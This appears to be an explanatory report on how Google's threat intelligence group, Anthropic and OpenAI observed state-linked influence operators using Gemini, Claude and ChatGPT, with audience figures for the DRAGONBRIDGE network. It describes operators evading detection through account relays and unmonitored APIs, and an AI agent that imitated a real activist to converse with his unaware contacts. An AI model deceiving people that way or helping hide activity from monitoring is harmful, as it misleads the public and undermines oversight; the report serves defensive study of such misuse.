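# Google Threat Intelligence Group on the Use of Gemini and Other Generative AI in Influence Operations

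## How Google observes influence operations and their use of AI

An information operation (IO) is a deceptive, coordinated attempt to influence an audience online. Operators usually deceive people about who is speaking. One operator may post under dozens of invented names (sockpuppet accounts), or a team may flood the comments under a news story to make its opinion look widely held (comment brigading). Google finds these campaigns on YouTube, on its blog host Blogger, and in the prompts that operators type into Gemini, its AI assistant. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks the people responsible and publishes reports on them. These reports increasingly cover generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, and especially large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots.

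Google treats influence operators separately from hacking groups. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), its first long study of how such groups use Gemini, uses the term advanced persistent threat (APT) for government-backed hacking, including both espionage and destructive attacks on computer networks. A hacking group succeeds when it gets into a system, while an influence operator can make no technical mistakes and still fail to reach an audience. One government may well sponsor both, but the two kinds of group want different things from a chatbot, and findings about one don't carry over to the other. Google found hacking groups from more than 20 countries among Gemini's users, and described influence operators from Iran, China and Russia.

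### TAG, Mandiant and GTIG

GTIG grew out of two teams that saw the problem from different positions. The Threat Analysis Group (TAG) worked inside Google. In Google's *Fog of War* (2023), a study of the cyber side of the war in Ukraine, TAG described its job as countering threats to Google and its users from government-backed attackers, coordinated information operations and serious cybercrime. Mandiant was an independent security company that investigated break-ins for its customers and sold intelligence about the groups behind them. In *Google + Mandiant*, Kurian (2022) announced on September 12, 2022 that Google had completed its purchase of Mandiant, and reported that Mandiant had intelligence staff in 22 countries and customers in 80.

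The two teams kept publishing under their own names for some time, and *Fog of War* lists them as separate authors. By January 2025, Google had combined TAG and Mandiant Intelligence as GTIG. (Google Threat Intelligence, the subject of Potti and Joyce's *Introducing Google Threat Intelligence* (2024), is a commercial product launched in May 2024, not the group.) According to The Stack's *What's in a name?*, GTIG did not replace the teams' separate naming schemes for hostile groups with a single one until July 2026, four years after Google signed the $5.4 billion deal. Two different names in older TAG and Mandiant reports may therefore refer to the same group.

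### Mandiant's assessment of August 2023

Google's later work builds on *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited* (Cantos, Riddell and Revelli, 2023), which Mandiant published on August 17, 2023, drawing on observations going back to 2019. The title fits hacking better than it fits influence operations. Mandiant wrote that the use of AI in intrusions "remains limited and primarily related to social engineering", or tricking people into handing over access, while influence operators had already "increasingly leveraged AI-generated content, particularly imagery and video". Mandiant expected the new tools to speed up both hacking and influence operations.

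Most of the AI use that Cantos and colleagues had seen in influence operations was fake portraits. Since 2019 they had found many campaigns that gave invented people faces made by generative adversarial networks, an older image technique that is good at realistic headshots. They linked such campaigns to actors aligned with ten countries, including Russia, China, Ethiopia and El Salvador. They had seen little AI-generated audio, and for text they had "not yet observed operations using LLMs". The closest example was from February 2023, when accounts belonging to DRAGONBRIDGE, a large pro-China spam network, accused ChatGPT of applying double standards to China and the United States.

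They predicted that generative AI would let small teams produce more than their staff could alone, including in languages the staff did not speak well, and that realistic fabrications might persuade people better than the older, cruder ones. They thought images and video would come first, though LLMs could also spread quickly.

The finding about text is weaker than it looks because competent machine-written text lacks the visible signs that can reveal a synthetic face. One portrait in a pro-Cuban network, for example, still carried a text box naming the website that had generated it. Analysts who study only published posts could easily miss a good deal of machine-written text, so they needed to look at what operators typed into a chatbot.

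### Three kinds of evidence

Google can observe how influence operators use its own chatbot, Gemini. When GTIG ties an account to a known operator, the account's prompts show what the operator wanted, often before anything reaches the public, and Google can also read Gemini's answers. Google can't see from this what the operator then does with the answers. The May 11 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that influence operators had asked for help with articles, other campaign material and code, but adds that "we have not identified this generated content in the wild". The operators may have discarded most of it, or they may have published it and nobody could match it to the prompts, since a lightly edited article looks like any other article. Google doesn't say which it thinks is more likely.

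Individual prompts are also ambiguous, since nearly everyone who asks for a translation of a news story or for help proofreading a paragraph has an innocent purpose. In the hacking section of the January 2025 study, for example, North Korean users asked for cover letters and average salaries. Google acknowledges that such requests would be normal for any job seeker, but connects them to North Korea's scheme for placing workers abroad under false identities because of who was asking.

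The record of removals is older and much larger. TAG published a quarterly bulletin with one entry for each campaign it acted against. Each entry gives the number of channels, blogs or advertising accounts, the country or company behind them, and usually the languages and political slant. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2024) for the second quarter lists 2,357 YouTube channels closed in May. They belonged to a campaign linked to a Russian consulting firm and praised Russia in Russian. Another entry, on Iran, covers four channels. The sponsors vary and include two Indian digital marketing firms and the Israeli company STOIC. One operation tied to people in the Philippines and India posted about food, sports and lifestyle, apparently for money.

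These entries are good evidence that a campaign existed and that Google acted against it, but they tell us little about the use of AI, which Google doesn't mention in the bulletin. They also give no viewing figures, so 2,357 channels could have had a large audience or almost none. Google does have YouTube's viewing data, and has used it elsewhere to judge how few real people watched DRAGONBRIDGE. In three of the entries, Google credits leads from OpenAI, Meta or both. A lead from OpenAI might suggest that the operators had used ChatGPT, but Google doesn't say in the bulletin whether they had.

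GTIG's analysts also collect campaign material from the rest of the internet, as Mandiant did before the merger. Of the three sources, only this one can capture the output of any company's AI tools in the form the public sees. But analysts have to infer from the content which tool was used. Careless operators sometimes leave clues. A manipulated clip from the Belarus-linked Ghostwriter campaign carried the watermark of a face-swapping app, and some articles on the fake news sites of CopyCop, a pro-Russia actor, included metadata indicating that someone had told an LLM to rewrite genuine news with a political slant. More often, analysts have to rely on resemblance. In May 2026 Google described videos from the pro-Russia campaign Operation Overload in which a voice closely matched that of a real journalist, and called this "suspected" AI voice cloning. Operators can also disguise AI output.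 Cantos and colleagues saw some of them add filters to synthetic portraits or retouch the faces.

Neither the January 2025 study nor the May 2026 report follows any item from the prompt to the published post to the number of people who read it. Claims about what AI does for influence operators therefore combine evidence about some campaigns' prompts with evidence about other campaigns' posts.

### How the January 2025 study worked

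The 2025 study is based on the prompts. In TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, a Google spokesperson said that GTIG did the research over the course of 2024.

GTIG began with groups it already knew. It tracks them and their infrastructure through what Google calls "a wide variety of technical signals". Google does not list the signals, presumably because a list would help the groups avoid detection. GTIG then compared those signals with activity on Google's own platforms to find the groups' use of Gemini. Human analysts reviewed the prompts with the help of an LLM, sorted them by actor and task, and looked for any use of AI that amounted to a new technique. Google does not say how many prompts a person read, which model the analysts used, or how often their judgments differed from the model's output.

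GTIG selects people first and then looks at their prompts. A request for synonyms therefore counts as operator activity if it comes from a tracked group, while a request for a hundred fake letters to the editor doesn't count if it comes from someone unknown to GTIG. This method is suited to studying what known operators do with Gemini, but it doesn't measure how much propaganda people make with Gemini overall.

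Google's main conclusion was that these groups were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". It added that current LLMs on their own were unlikely to give them "breakthrough capabilities", a phrase that the May 2026 report repeats and neither report defines. In hacking, one guess is that it means an attack no one could have carried out before, but it is much less clear what would qualify in influence work. Producing ten times as many articles at the same cost might be only a productivity gain or a real change in the threat, depending on whether volume had been limiting the campaign.

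### What Google does with the findings

Google disables the accounts and passes what it has learned to the teams that build Gemini. Google says those teams can use it to improve the model itself or its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for requests or answers that break the rules. Google also publishes its findings so that other companies can look for the same groups.

Better refusals probably help less against influence operators than against hackers, because Gemini can decline to write ransomware but can hardly decline to translate an article about the American economy into Farsi. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TechTarget that attackers who use AI for code have a huge range of ways to speed up their work without asking for anything the model's guardrails forbid. This is even more true of persuasion, where most of the product is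 ordinary prose. Closing the account is more reliable, but Google can then no longer see what the account's owner is doing, and the owner can go elsewhere.

### Blind spots

The study covers the Gemini web application, where a person types prompts and reads the replies. It leaves out the programming interface (API), through which other software can send prompts automatically. This may be the most serious gap for influence operations in particular, because someone who wants a script to rewrite hundreds of news stories a day would more naturally use an API, or a model on their own machine. The study may have recorded many small editorial tasks, such as polishing headlines, partly because people use the web application for that kind of work.

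Google also reports shares without totals. Iranian groups sent three quarters of the prompts from influence operators, but that could mean 300 prompts or 300,000. Google does give the number of groups (eight Iranian, four Russian and three Chinese), and with so few, one busy group could change the percentages considerably. Without totals, nobody outside Google can tell whether use rose or fell from one report to the next.

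Groups that GTIG had not yet identified are missing from the prompt data. For known groups, the study mentions only scattered cases of other AI tools, such as the commercial service DRAGONBRIDGE used to make videos of AI-generated news presenters. The prompt figures count only Gemini use and leave out whatever the same groups did with rival products or with models they ran themselves. Google raised this problem when it found that Russian hacking groups barely used Gemini. It suggested that they might be avoiding Western platforms that could monitor them, using Russian tools, hosting models locally, or just preferring another Western chatbot. The same reasoning applies to influence operators. Some of the Russian ones asked Gemini about tools for building chatbots and working with LLMs, which Google read as a possible interest in having AI on infrastructure they control. The country figures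 therefore rank only Gemini use, and a country low on the list may use other AI tools heavily.

Matching accounts to groups has probably become harder since. In May 2026 Google described tools that pool many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one relay, and others that register new accounts automatically. Such a relay can hide one user's pattern of activity among everyone else's. The named cases involve Chinese hacking groups, not influence operators, but anyone can download the tools. Google suggests that AI companies analyse the network data these relays leave behind.

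Google also had an interest in the result. It was reporting on misuse of its own product, using logs that outsiders cannot inspect, and it found that the product had not made anyone much more dangerous. Google's *AI and security* (2025) presents the study alongside recommendations for policymakers released the same day. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, used the findings to argue that "the defenders are still ahead -- for now" and, as TechTarget reported, called for policies that would help American companies keep their lead in AI.

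None of this shows that the finding is wrong. Delamotte and Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point both told TechTarget that it matched what they had seen, although their comments were mostly about code and malware, so they offer little support for the part about influence operations. Google has also published less favorable findings. Google (2025) reported in November that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using AI-enabled malware in live operations. The May 2026 report describes malicious Android software that sends requests to Gemini, which Google would have had reason to leave out if it were set on protecting Gemini's reputation.

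GTIG has since widened its sources. The May 2026 report combines Gemini data with Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and GTIG's own research. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports of September 8, 2026, and November 16 both cover "Gemini and other non-Google tools". Google's information about the use of rival products is now better but still incomplete, because it does not hold the prompt logs of other companies' chatbots.

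## What influence operators asked Gemini to do

Most of the requests from influence operators that Google described in January 2025 were for small, everyday newsroom or marketing tasks, such as providing background on the news, writing article titles, translating text, and suggesting synonyms and hashtags. Google describes each request in about a line and doesn't publish the prompts or Gemini's answers, so readers can't judge how good the help was. The requests below follow the order in which a campaign would need them.

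### Research

Chinese and Russian groups used Gemini mainly for research. DRAGONBRIDGE, the pro-China spam network, asked about the features of social media platforms and about subjects of strategic interest to the Chinese government. Google says Chinese operators asked about Taiwanese politicians and their actions toward China, American political figures' attitudes to China, and foreign press coverage of the country. They also asked about the "five poisons", Beijing's term for movements it regards as threats, such as Falun Gong and Taiwanese independence.

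Iranian operators asked about the Iran-Iraq war and countries' policies toward the Middle East, and for overviews of current events in particular regions. Russian operators asked about the war in Ukraine and the subscription plans of online services.

A search engine could have answered most of these questions, though Gemini probably saved the operators some reading, particularly in foreign languages. A few requests were closer to an analyst's work. For example, Chinese operators asked for the main points of a video and showed an interest in judging the impact and risk of certain events.

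### Personas

A persona is an invented identity through which an operator posts, such as a fake journalist or local resident. Google includes "developing personas" among the uses it saw, but its examples are slight: an Iranian request for a logo and a Chinese request for a media company's profile. Both would help make a fake organization look real, but neither creates an invented person.

Hackers seem to have gone further than influence operators. In February 2026 Google reported that APT42, an Iranian hacking group, had given Gemini a target's biography and used it to devise a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond. That effort makes sense for a hacker who wants one particular person to open an email, but it may not for an influence operator who needs a hundred accounts to leave short comments.

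### Writing and rewriting

Most of the writing requests Google lists came from Iranian operators. Some wanted new text, including a report critical of Bahrain and a description of how a popular American television show perpetuates harmful stereotypes. Others supplied text and asked Gemini to reformulate a passage about Sharia law, paraphrase an account of improvements to Iran's export economy, or rewrite a text on immigration and crime in a particular style or tone. One request was for text criticizing a government minister. Google notes that Iranian groups habitually mix original and borrowed material, and rewriting makes the borrowed part harder to trace.

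DRAGONBRIDGE asked for articles or other content in only a few cases. The Chinese examples include articles about AI and about social movements in specific regions, and a summary of the trailer for a film about a Chinese dissident. Russian operators had Gemini rewrite article titles, draft a proposal for a social media agency, and brainstorm a public relations campaign with visual designs. These last requests would be ordinary for an advertising firm, and some influence operators work at such firms.

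### Translation and localization

Operators from all three countries commonly asked Gemini to translate text. Iranian operators translated news-like articles and then asked Gemini to explain particular phrases in them. They also wanted localization, which means adapting a translation to its readers' language and culture. They asked for translations that seemed human and for text that sounded like a native English speaker had written it. They also asked how to translate Farsi idioms and proverbs into other languages, and requested a French headline that would attract readers.

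Much of the translation was into the operators' own languages. Iranian operators asked Gemini to translate news about the American economy and government into Farsi in a specified tone, along with texts on human rights, international law and the Iranian election. The request for a tone suggests that they meant to publish at least some of it for Farsi readers. Russian operators translated to and from Russian, including technical and business terms, and Chinese operators asked for summaries along with translations.

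Of these tasks, a chatbot probably helps a foreign campaign most with localization. Clumsy phrasing has long given such campaigns away, and good translators cost money. Google similarly wrote in February 2026 that LLMs can largely remove the bad grammar and lack of cultural context that used to warn targets of phishing emails.

### Widening the audience

Iranian operators also asked for help attracting an audience. They requested text and titles written to rank higher in search results, a practice called search engine optimization (SEO). They wanted catchy or urgent titles and hashtags for videos, in English and Farsi, and Islam-themed titles for preview images on social media. Some asked for ways to increase engagement. Russian operators asked for a content strategy covering different platforms and regions. Google adds that influence operators researched how to automate distribution and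 better hide their activity.

AI could help influence campaigns most by attracting readers, since many campaigns can already produce more than anyone reads. But Gemini's advice is the kind found in free marketing guides, and Google doesn't report that any of it brought in more readers.

### Russian interest in building AI tools

Several Russian requests were about AI itself. Besides the questions about building chatbots and connecting to LLMs, operators asked how generative AI platforms compare, and one asked for options for analyzing the content of texts.

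Google plausibly suggests that the pro-Russia operators may want AI of their own. They may instead want to rent another company's model, since they also asked about subscription plans and the details of programming interfaces. In either case, the study would not capture that work. At least one pro-Russia actor, CopyCop, had apparently already gone beyond asking questions and used an LLM to rewrite genuine news.

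### Who sent the prompts

| Country | Groups | Share of influence operators' prompts | Largest users within the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 8 | About 75% | No groups named |
| China | 3 | About 25% together with Russia | DRAGONBRIDGE, about three quarters |
| Russia | 4 | About 25% together with China | KRYMSKYBRIDGE, half; former Prigozhin entities, about 40% |

Google links KRYMSKYBRIDGE to a Russian consulting firm that works for the Russian government. The second Russian cluster consists of actors associated with state-sponsored entities that the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin once controlled. Google also saw some use of Gemini by Doppelganger, a Russian campaign known for imitating the websites of real news outlets, but gives no figure.

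Eight of the 15 groups (53%) were Iranian, and they sent 75% of the prompts. The average Iranian group therefore sent about 9.4% of the total, roughly 2.6 times the 3.6% sent by the average Chinese or Russian group. DRAGONBRIDGE sent three quarters of the Chinese prompts. Its share of all prompts must be below about 19%, because Chinese and Russian groups together sent only 25%. If the two countries had each sent half of that 25%, DRAGONBRIDGE would have sent about 9% of all prompts and KRYMSKYBRIDGE about 6%.

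Google calls DRAGONBRIDGE the most prolific influence actor it tracks, yet the network sent less than a fifth of the prompts, and most of those were research questions. Its few requests to Gemini for articles can't account for how much it publishes.

The ranking by prompts is a poor ranking of threats, partly because a single prompt can be a request for one synonym or for a whole batch of posts. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a Kenyan operator had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, produce political tweets in batches of 50. A skilled team may also need fewer prompts than a beginner, who may resend the same one until the answer looks right.

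Gemini counts also leave out work done with rival products. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) found that a Russian operation using ChatGPT had also tried to make videos with other companies' tools. Finally, a campaign's effect depends heavily on where the text goes. Ten scripts read on national radio will probably reach more people than ten thousand posts from accounts nobody follows.

### The same finding in later reports

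In its November 2025 report, Google expressed much less concern about influence operations than about malware. Operators were still using Gemini for research, writing and translation, but some had newly asked for help building tools to automate parts of their work. Google had not found the resulting articles in public and had no evidence that the automation worked.

In February 2026 Google added Saudi Arabia to its list of countries, which already included China, Iran and Russia. Operators from all four were producing political satire and propaganda for digital platforms and for physical media such as printed posters. Google again reported that it had not identified the generated content in the wild and had seen no successful automation. The posters make the first finding less reassuring, because an analyst who monitors the internet is unlikely to notice a printed poster unless somebody photographs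 it.

The February report also comes closest to explaining what Google means by a breakthrough. It sets a high but vague standard, a capability that would "fundamentally alter the threat landscape".

By May 2026 Google thought that operators were having more success building tools for their own work, and it saw them using more AI-generated narration on contentious political subjects. Its verdict on breakthroughs stayed the same, but the section on influence operations no longer said outright that there was no evidence of successful automation. In the report's much more dramatic opening summary, Google wrote that AI tools help to fabricate "digital consensus" by producing synthetic media and deepfakes at scale, and gave Operation Overload as its example. The section itself describes suspected voice cloning in that campaign's videos, which supports the claim about deepfakes much better than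 the claim about scale.

In September 2026 Google reported Iranian prompts for images to use with personas, which partly fills the gap left by the logo and the company profile. Google had not seen operators successfully use interactive bots, accounts on which a model converses with people, in live campaigns. The use of AI in hacking had advanced faster. According to the same report, as quoted by Gizmodo, groups were upgrading their scripts into "highly autonomous systems" that could make decisions without human oversight. Google's November 2026 report opened with the same trend, a move from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work together.

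### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

Other AI companies can check Google's conclusion against their own logs. Anthropic's first threat report, in 2025, covered a paid influence service that used Claude to run personas. In September 2026, Anthropic described nine more influence operations, from a set of cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It chose these cases as its most notable and novel, whereas Google was summarizing the general activity of the groups it tracks. Anthropic's cases would therefore look more alarming even if both companies had seen the same activity.

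The companies largely agree that influence operations drew little response from real audiences. Anthropic rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One to Category Six. It put the Kenyan tweets in Category One, which covers content confined to one community on one platform. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. That operation reached only Category Two because hardly anyone outside the network responded. Anthropic writes that most of the content it found "drew little or no authentic engagement".

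The main exceptions were backed by working broadcasters. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the mercenary Wagner Group had created. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four, but its audience came from the station's FM broadcasts rather than from AI. The operator also had Claude write employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire.

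The most successful influence operation OpenAI has disrupted fits the same pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes this Russian operation in Latin America, which it calls Dark Clark. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated it Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it.

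People did much of the persuasion. The operators ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, and recruited local staff who didn't know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the center published appeared to be those employees' own research. ChatGPT did help create fake leaked documents. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) adds that the operators impersonated officials, tricked schools into holding events they could use as anti-Ukrainian propaganda, and planted fabricated stories in legitimate media. An operation can evidently reach Category Five with AI in a supporting role, which is some evidence for Google's view. A count of prompts could also be badly misleading, since so many of this operation's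 prompts were for paperwork.

OpenAI's second case was Iranian and closer to what Google had seen in 2024. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes operators who used seven fake Western journalists and got nearly 100 articles published. Google's January 2025 examples included no full personas like these.

Anthropic's evidence of automation is harder to reconcile with Google's account. The company found one person in rural Bangladesh running a script named "fake_news_3.py" through 29 Claude accounts. Each run produced 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Other software turned the output into videos and queued them for YouTube, sometimes months ahead. The operator had little to do once the system was running. Google described better tooling three months after reporting no successful automation on Gemini, so timing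 may explain part of the difference.

Anthropic also found a live conversational operation. People it linked to the Mojahedin (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group, had an AI agent study roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used the agent to hold political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, didn't realize that AI was involved. This is very close to the kind of interactive bot that Google had not seen succeed. The agent evidently succeeded in keeping conversations going, but Anthropic rated the wider operation only Category Two and did not show that it changed anyone's mind.

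Anthropic also matched generated text to published text, which Google had not reported doing. A post on Sputnik Africa's X account was identical to Claude's output, and a matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views. Google's failure to find Gemini's articles in public is therefore weak evidence that operators never published them.

These findings don't contradict Google outright, because the companies were mostly watching different people. Anthropic's cases include a French agency, a Turkish technology company, a lone operator in Bangladesh and an exile movement, none of which appears among the influence groups Google named in January 2025. Overlap is most likely in Iran and Russia. Anthropic linked the radio operation to Wagner's former influence branch, and Lautman sees a possible connection between Dark Clark and Prigozhin's old network, which accounted for about 40% of the Russian activity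 Google saw. Each of the three companies may have seen the part of that network that used its chatbot.

Google's conclusion is well supported if a breakthrough means a larger audience, but less convincing if it can also mean one person doing work that used to need an office. Anthropic found three Iranian state-aligned accounts using Claude to write doctrine manuals, persona systems and ministerial plans, work that it thinks would otherwise have required a fully staffed program office. The Iranian operators Google described in January 2025 were asking Gemini for synonyms and video titles. Google would presumably call both uses productivity gains, but the later use of Claude could let a much smaller organization run a national campaign.

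## DRAGONBRIDGE's AI-made videos and their small audience

Google can report how many people watched DRAGONBRIDGE's videos, which the prompts don't show. The network was already publishing huge amounts before it started using AI video, and almost nobody was watching. That makes it a good case for checking whether AI affects audience size.

### How the network works

DRAGONBRIDGE treats its accounts as disposable. Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* reports that the network uses thousands of accounts at any given time and buys them from people who create Google accounts in bulk. Previous owners had used some of these accounts to make money. Those accounts then went quiet before returning to post DRAGONBRIDGE videos and blogs.

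Most of DRAGONBRIDGE's posts have no political message. They are clips of animals, landscapes, food and sports, often with blurry pictures and garbled sound. One video still contained "Lorem Ipsum", the dummy text designers use to fill a layout. Google calls this material "misdirecting spam", presumably because it makes a channel look less like part of a political campaign. Only a small fraction of the accounts (Google doesn't give a figure) post pro-China views or criticism of the United States, mainly for Chinese speakers.

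Butler (2024), in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, writes that in their political posts the operators usually respond to breaking news within a few weeks, and that the results look rushed. In May 2024, for example, they began posting about protests on American campuses over the Israel-Hamas war, and used the arrests of students to portray the United States as hypocritical about free speech. They make videos for elections and other foreseeable events in advance and release them in bulk.

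DRAGONBRIDGE can make better videos than it usually does. In August 2022, when China held military drills around Taiwan, Google saw the network's channels quickly upload well-produced military videos with matching titles and hashtags, and without the usual filler in between. Google doesn't say whether AI was used to make them. The poor quality of the network's other videos may therefore be partly a choice, or a result of putting little effort into most subjects.

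### Presenters and images

In 2022 the social media analytics company Graphika reported that DRAGONBRIDGE was using AI-generated news presenters. Cantos and colleagues write that the presenters were made with Synthesia, a commercial video generator. According to Butler, the presenters looked lifelike, but the rest of the videos used the familiar stock images, news footage taken from the internet and robotic English voiceover.

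In March 2023, DRAGONBRIDGE used AI-generated images that portrayed American leaders negatively. Cantos and colleagues traced at least one of them to the journalist Eliot Higgins, who had made it with the image generator Midjourney, apparently to demonstrate the tool, and had posted it publicly. In May 2023, the network released a short news segment with another synthetic presenter, this time probably made on the company D-ID's platform. Its largest AI campaign up to mid-2024 was a set of videos attacking Taiwan's outgoing president in January 2024.

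None of this took much technical skill. The operators got their presenters from a supplier, much as they got their accounts, and copied at least one of their AI pictures.

DRAGONBRIDGE also tried formats without AI. In 2022 Google found videos with human narrators, a talk show with a real person on camera, animated political cartoons, and political messages mixed in with beauty advice and cooking tips. Google doesn't credit any of these with winning the network a real audience either. The synthetic presenter looks like one more in a long series of experiments.

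### Audience figures for 2022 and 2023

Google has published audience figures for two years. The counts in parentheses below come from multiplying its percentages by its totals.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube channels disabled | 53,177 | Over 57,000 |
| Channels with no subscribers | 58% (about 30,800) | 80% (about 45,600) |
| Videos suspended | Total not given | Over 900,000 |
| Videos with no views | 42% | 30% (about 270,000) |
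| Videos with fewer than 100 views | 83% | Over 65% (at least 585,000) |

DRAGONBRIDGE's blogs also had a small audience. Of those Google removed in December 2022, nearly 95% had ten views or fewer, and over 96% had no comments.

These numbers are very low for a network of this size, but they changed between 2022 and 2023 in ways Google doesn't discuss. The number of disabled channels with at least one subscriber fell from about 22,300 to roughly 11,400. But the share of videos with at least 100 views rose from 17% to something under 35%, so it may have doubled in the year when the network was adding AI presenters and images.

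There isn't enough evidence to credit AI with that rise. Butler writes that the videos' engagement came almost entirely from other DRAGONBRIDGE accounts, so the operators may have watched more of their own videos. Google may also have taken longer to find some channels, or the mix of filler may have changed. Still, if close to 35% of 900,000 videos had 100 views or more, those videos collected over 31 million views. Butler doesn't say how many of the views came from real people, only that the network got "practically no organic engagement".

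### Removals since 2023

Google counts DRAGONBRIDGE removals in "instances". It reported over 50,000 in 2022, over 65,000 in 2023 and over 10,000 in the first quarter of 2024, for a lifetime total of more than 175,000. An instance must be roughly an account, channel or blog, since Google removed over 900,000 videos in 2023 alone. The totals support this, because Google had closed 100,960 accounts by the end of 2022, and adding the figures for 2023 and early 2024 gives just under 176,000.

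Google's quarterly bulletin is the best source for later periods. It lists an "ongoing investigation" into a Chinese network that posts in Chinese and English about China and American foreign affairs. The network's size, subjects and languages fit DRAGONBRIDGE, though the entry doesn't name it.

| Quarter | YouTube channels closed | Blogs closed |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 6,846 | 1,209 |
| Q3 2024 | 19,340 | 2,451 |
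| Q2 2025 | 7,735 | 0 |
| Q3 2025 | 11,514 | 1 |
| Q1 2026 | 5,952 | 0 |
| Q2 2026 | 9,173 | 0 |

If this is DRAGONBRIDGE, these six quarters alone bring its lifetime total to more than 235,000 channels. Removals haven't grown steadily. They rose each year in the second quarter, but the third quarter of 2025 had far fewer than the third quarter of 2024. Google removed 15,125 channels in the first half of 2026, a little over half the pace of 2023. Cheap AI video evidently hasn't led to a sharp rise in the number of channels Google closes, though each channel could now carry more videos, and Google no longer reports how many videos there are.

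DRAGONBRIDGE's blogs have almost disappeared. Google closed 2,451 of them in the third quarter of 2024 and just one in the same quarter of 2025. The operators may have given up on Blogger, where hardly anyone was reading their posts.

Other networks sometimes lose more channels than this one. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) reports that a single campaign supporting the Indonesian government lost 2,854 channels in March 2026, while the Chinese network lost 1,096. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the Chinese network's monthly losses were back up to 5,090 by May. Removals depend on how many channels Google finds as well as how many the operators create, so a quiet month could mean that the operators slowed down or that they hid better. The latest published audience figures for the network are for 2023.

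### Did AI make a difference?

Butler claims that AI-generated videos and images have "not resulted in significantly higher engagement from real viewers". Google is in a better position than anyone to know this for YouTube, but it hasn't published the comparison needed to show it, between AI videos and ordinary ones on the same subjects, from channels of similar age, over the same number of days online. It also doesn't say how many of the 900,000 videos used AI, or how large a rise would count as significant.

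The percentages for the whole network don't show how many views the political videos got, because they mostly describe filler. If 5% of the videos suspended in 2023 were political, that would be 45,000 videos, and each could have had thousands of views without changing the headline figures, since up to 315,000 videos had at least 100 views. Google's statement that real people ignored the political material is believable, but it rests on data that only Google has seen.

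A low view count may also reflect Google's detection as much as the videos' appeal, because a channel that Google closes after a few days has had little time to find viewers. Google doesn't publish how long the channels lasted. It said it was removing the network's content so aggressively because real users might eventually take notice.

Even a perfect comparison might not reveal much about the power of AI, because these channels had no way of reaching people, however convincing their presenters were. Cantos and colleagues describe a much better distributed example from May 2023, an AI-generated picture that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon. The Russian state outlet RT shared it on Twitter, as did a verified account posing as part of Bloomberg, and American stock prices briefly fell. The picture probably took no more skill to make than DRAGONBRIDGE's videos, but it came from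 accounts that people were likely to see and, in the case of the fake Bloomberg account, to believe.

### The exception on X

One small part of the network got more engagement from people who seemed genuine, mainly on X, though Butler calls that engagement limited and gives no numbers. Mandiant found these accounts in 2023 on other companies' platforms, where they posed as American residents and posted about American politics. They copied posts from real users, used AI-generated images, and joined "follow trains", in which accounts promise to follow one another and unwitting people join in.

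AI is unlikely to have been the main cause. The operators changed several things at once, and it is easier to see how the other changes would have helped. Follow trains supply followers, which the YouTube channels lacked. Posts copied from Americans were written for other Americans and had none of the mistranslations common in the network's own English. Mandiant saw no significant engagement with the network's AI images of American leaders in March 2023, which suggests that images alone weren't enough.

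The platform may also matter. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, describes an X takedown in August 2026 as the company's first public one in years. If X was slower than YouTube to remove fake accounts in 2023, those accounts had more time to build a following. The evidence about who was responding is also weaker for X. Google can check YouTube's records to see which accounts watched a video, but Mandiant had to judge from outside whether X users were real, which is why Butler used the phrase "seemingly authentic".

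AI could play a bigger role in future. If the accounts did well because they sounded American, a language model can now write in that voice for any number of accounts, without anyone having to copy posts. That would matter much more than a synthetic newsreader, but DRAGONBRIDGE's Gemini prompts from 2024 showed little sign of this use.

### Producing and persuading

Research outside Google also supports caution about reading too much into AI output. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found in *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report, that generative AI had increased the speed and scale of production, whereas researchers had expected more sophisticated campaigns that could deceive audiences, especially around elections. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns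 influence public opinion remains an open question.

DiResta spent years analyzing networks like this one at the Stanford Internet Observatory, and had figures from Twitter that resemble Google's. Shortly before the 2022 American midterms, Twitter released data on six fake networks, three of which it linked to China and three to Iran. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes, but the most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements. One post can spread widely even when nearly all of a network's other posts are ignored, and Butler gives no figure for DRAGONBRIDGE's most popular video.

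The August 2026 takedown shows that account counts can mislead. X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, but DiResta notes that it linked only 200 of them, or 0.1%, to posts about American AI and energy policy. DiResta's rule for such cases is not to treat evidence of effort as evidence of impact.

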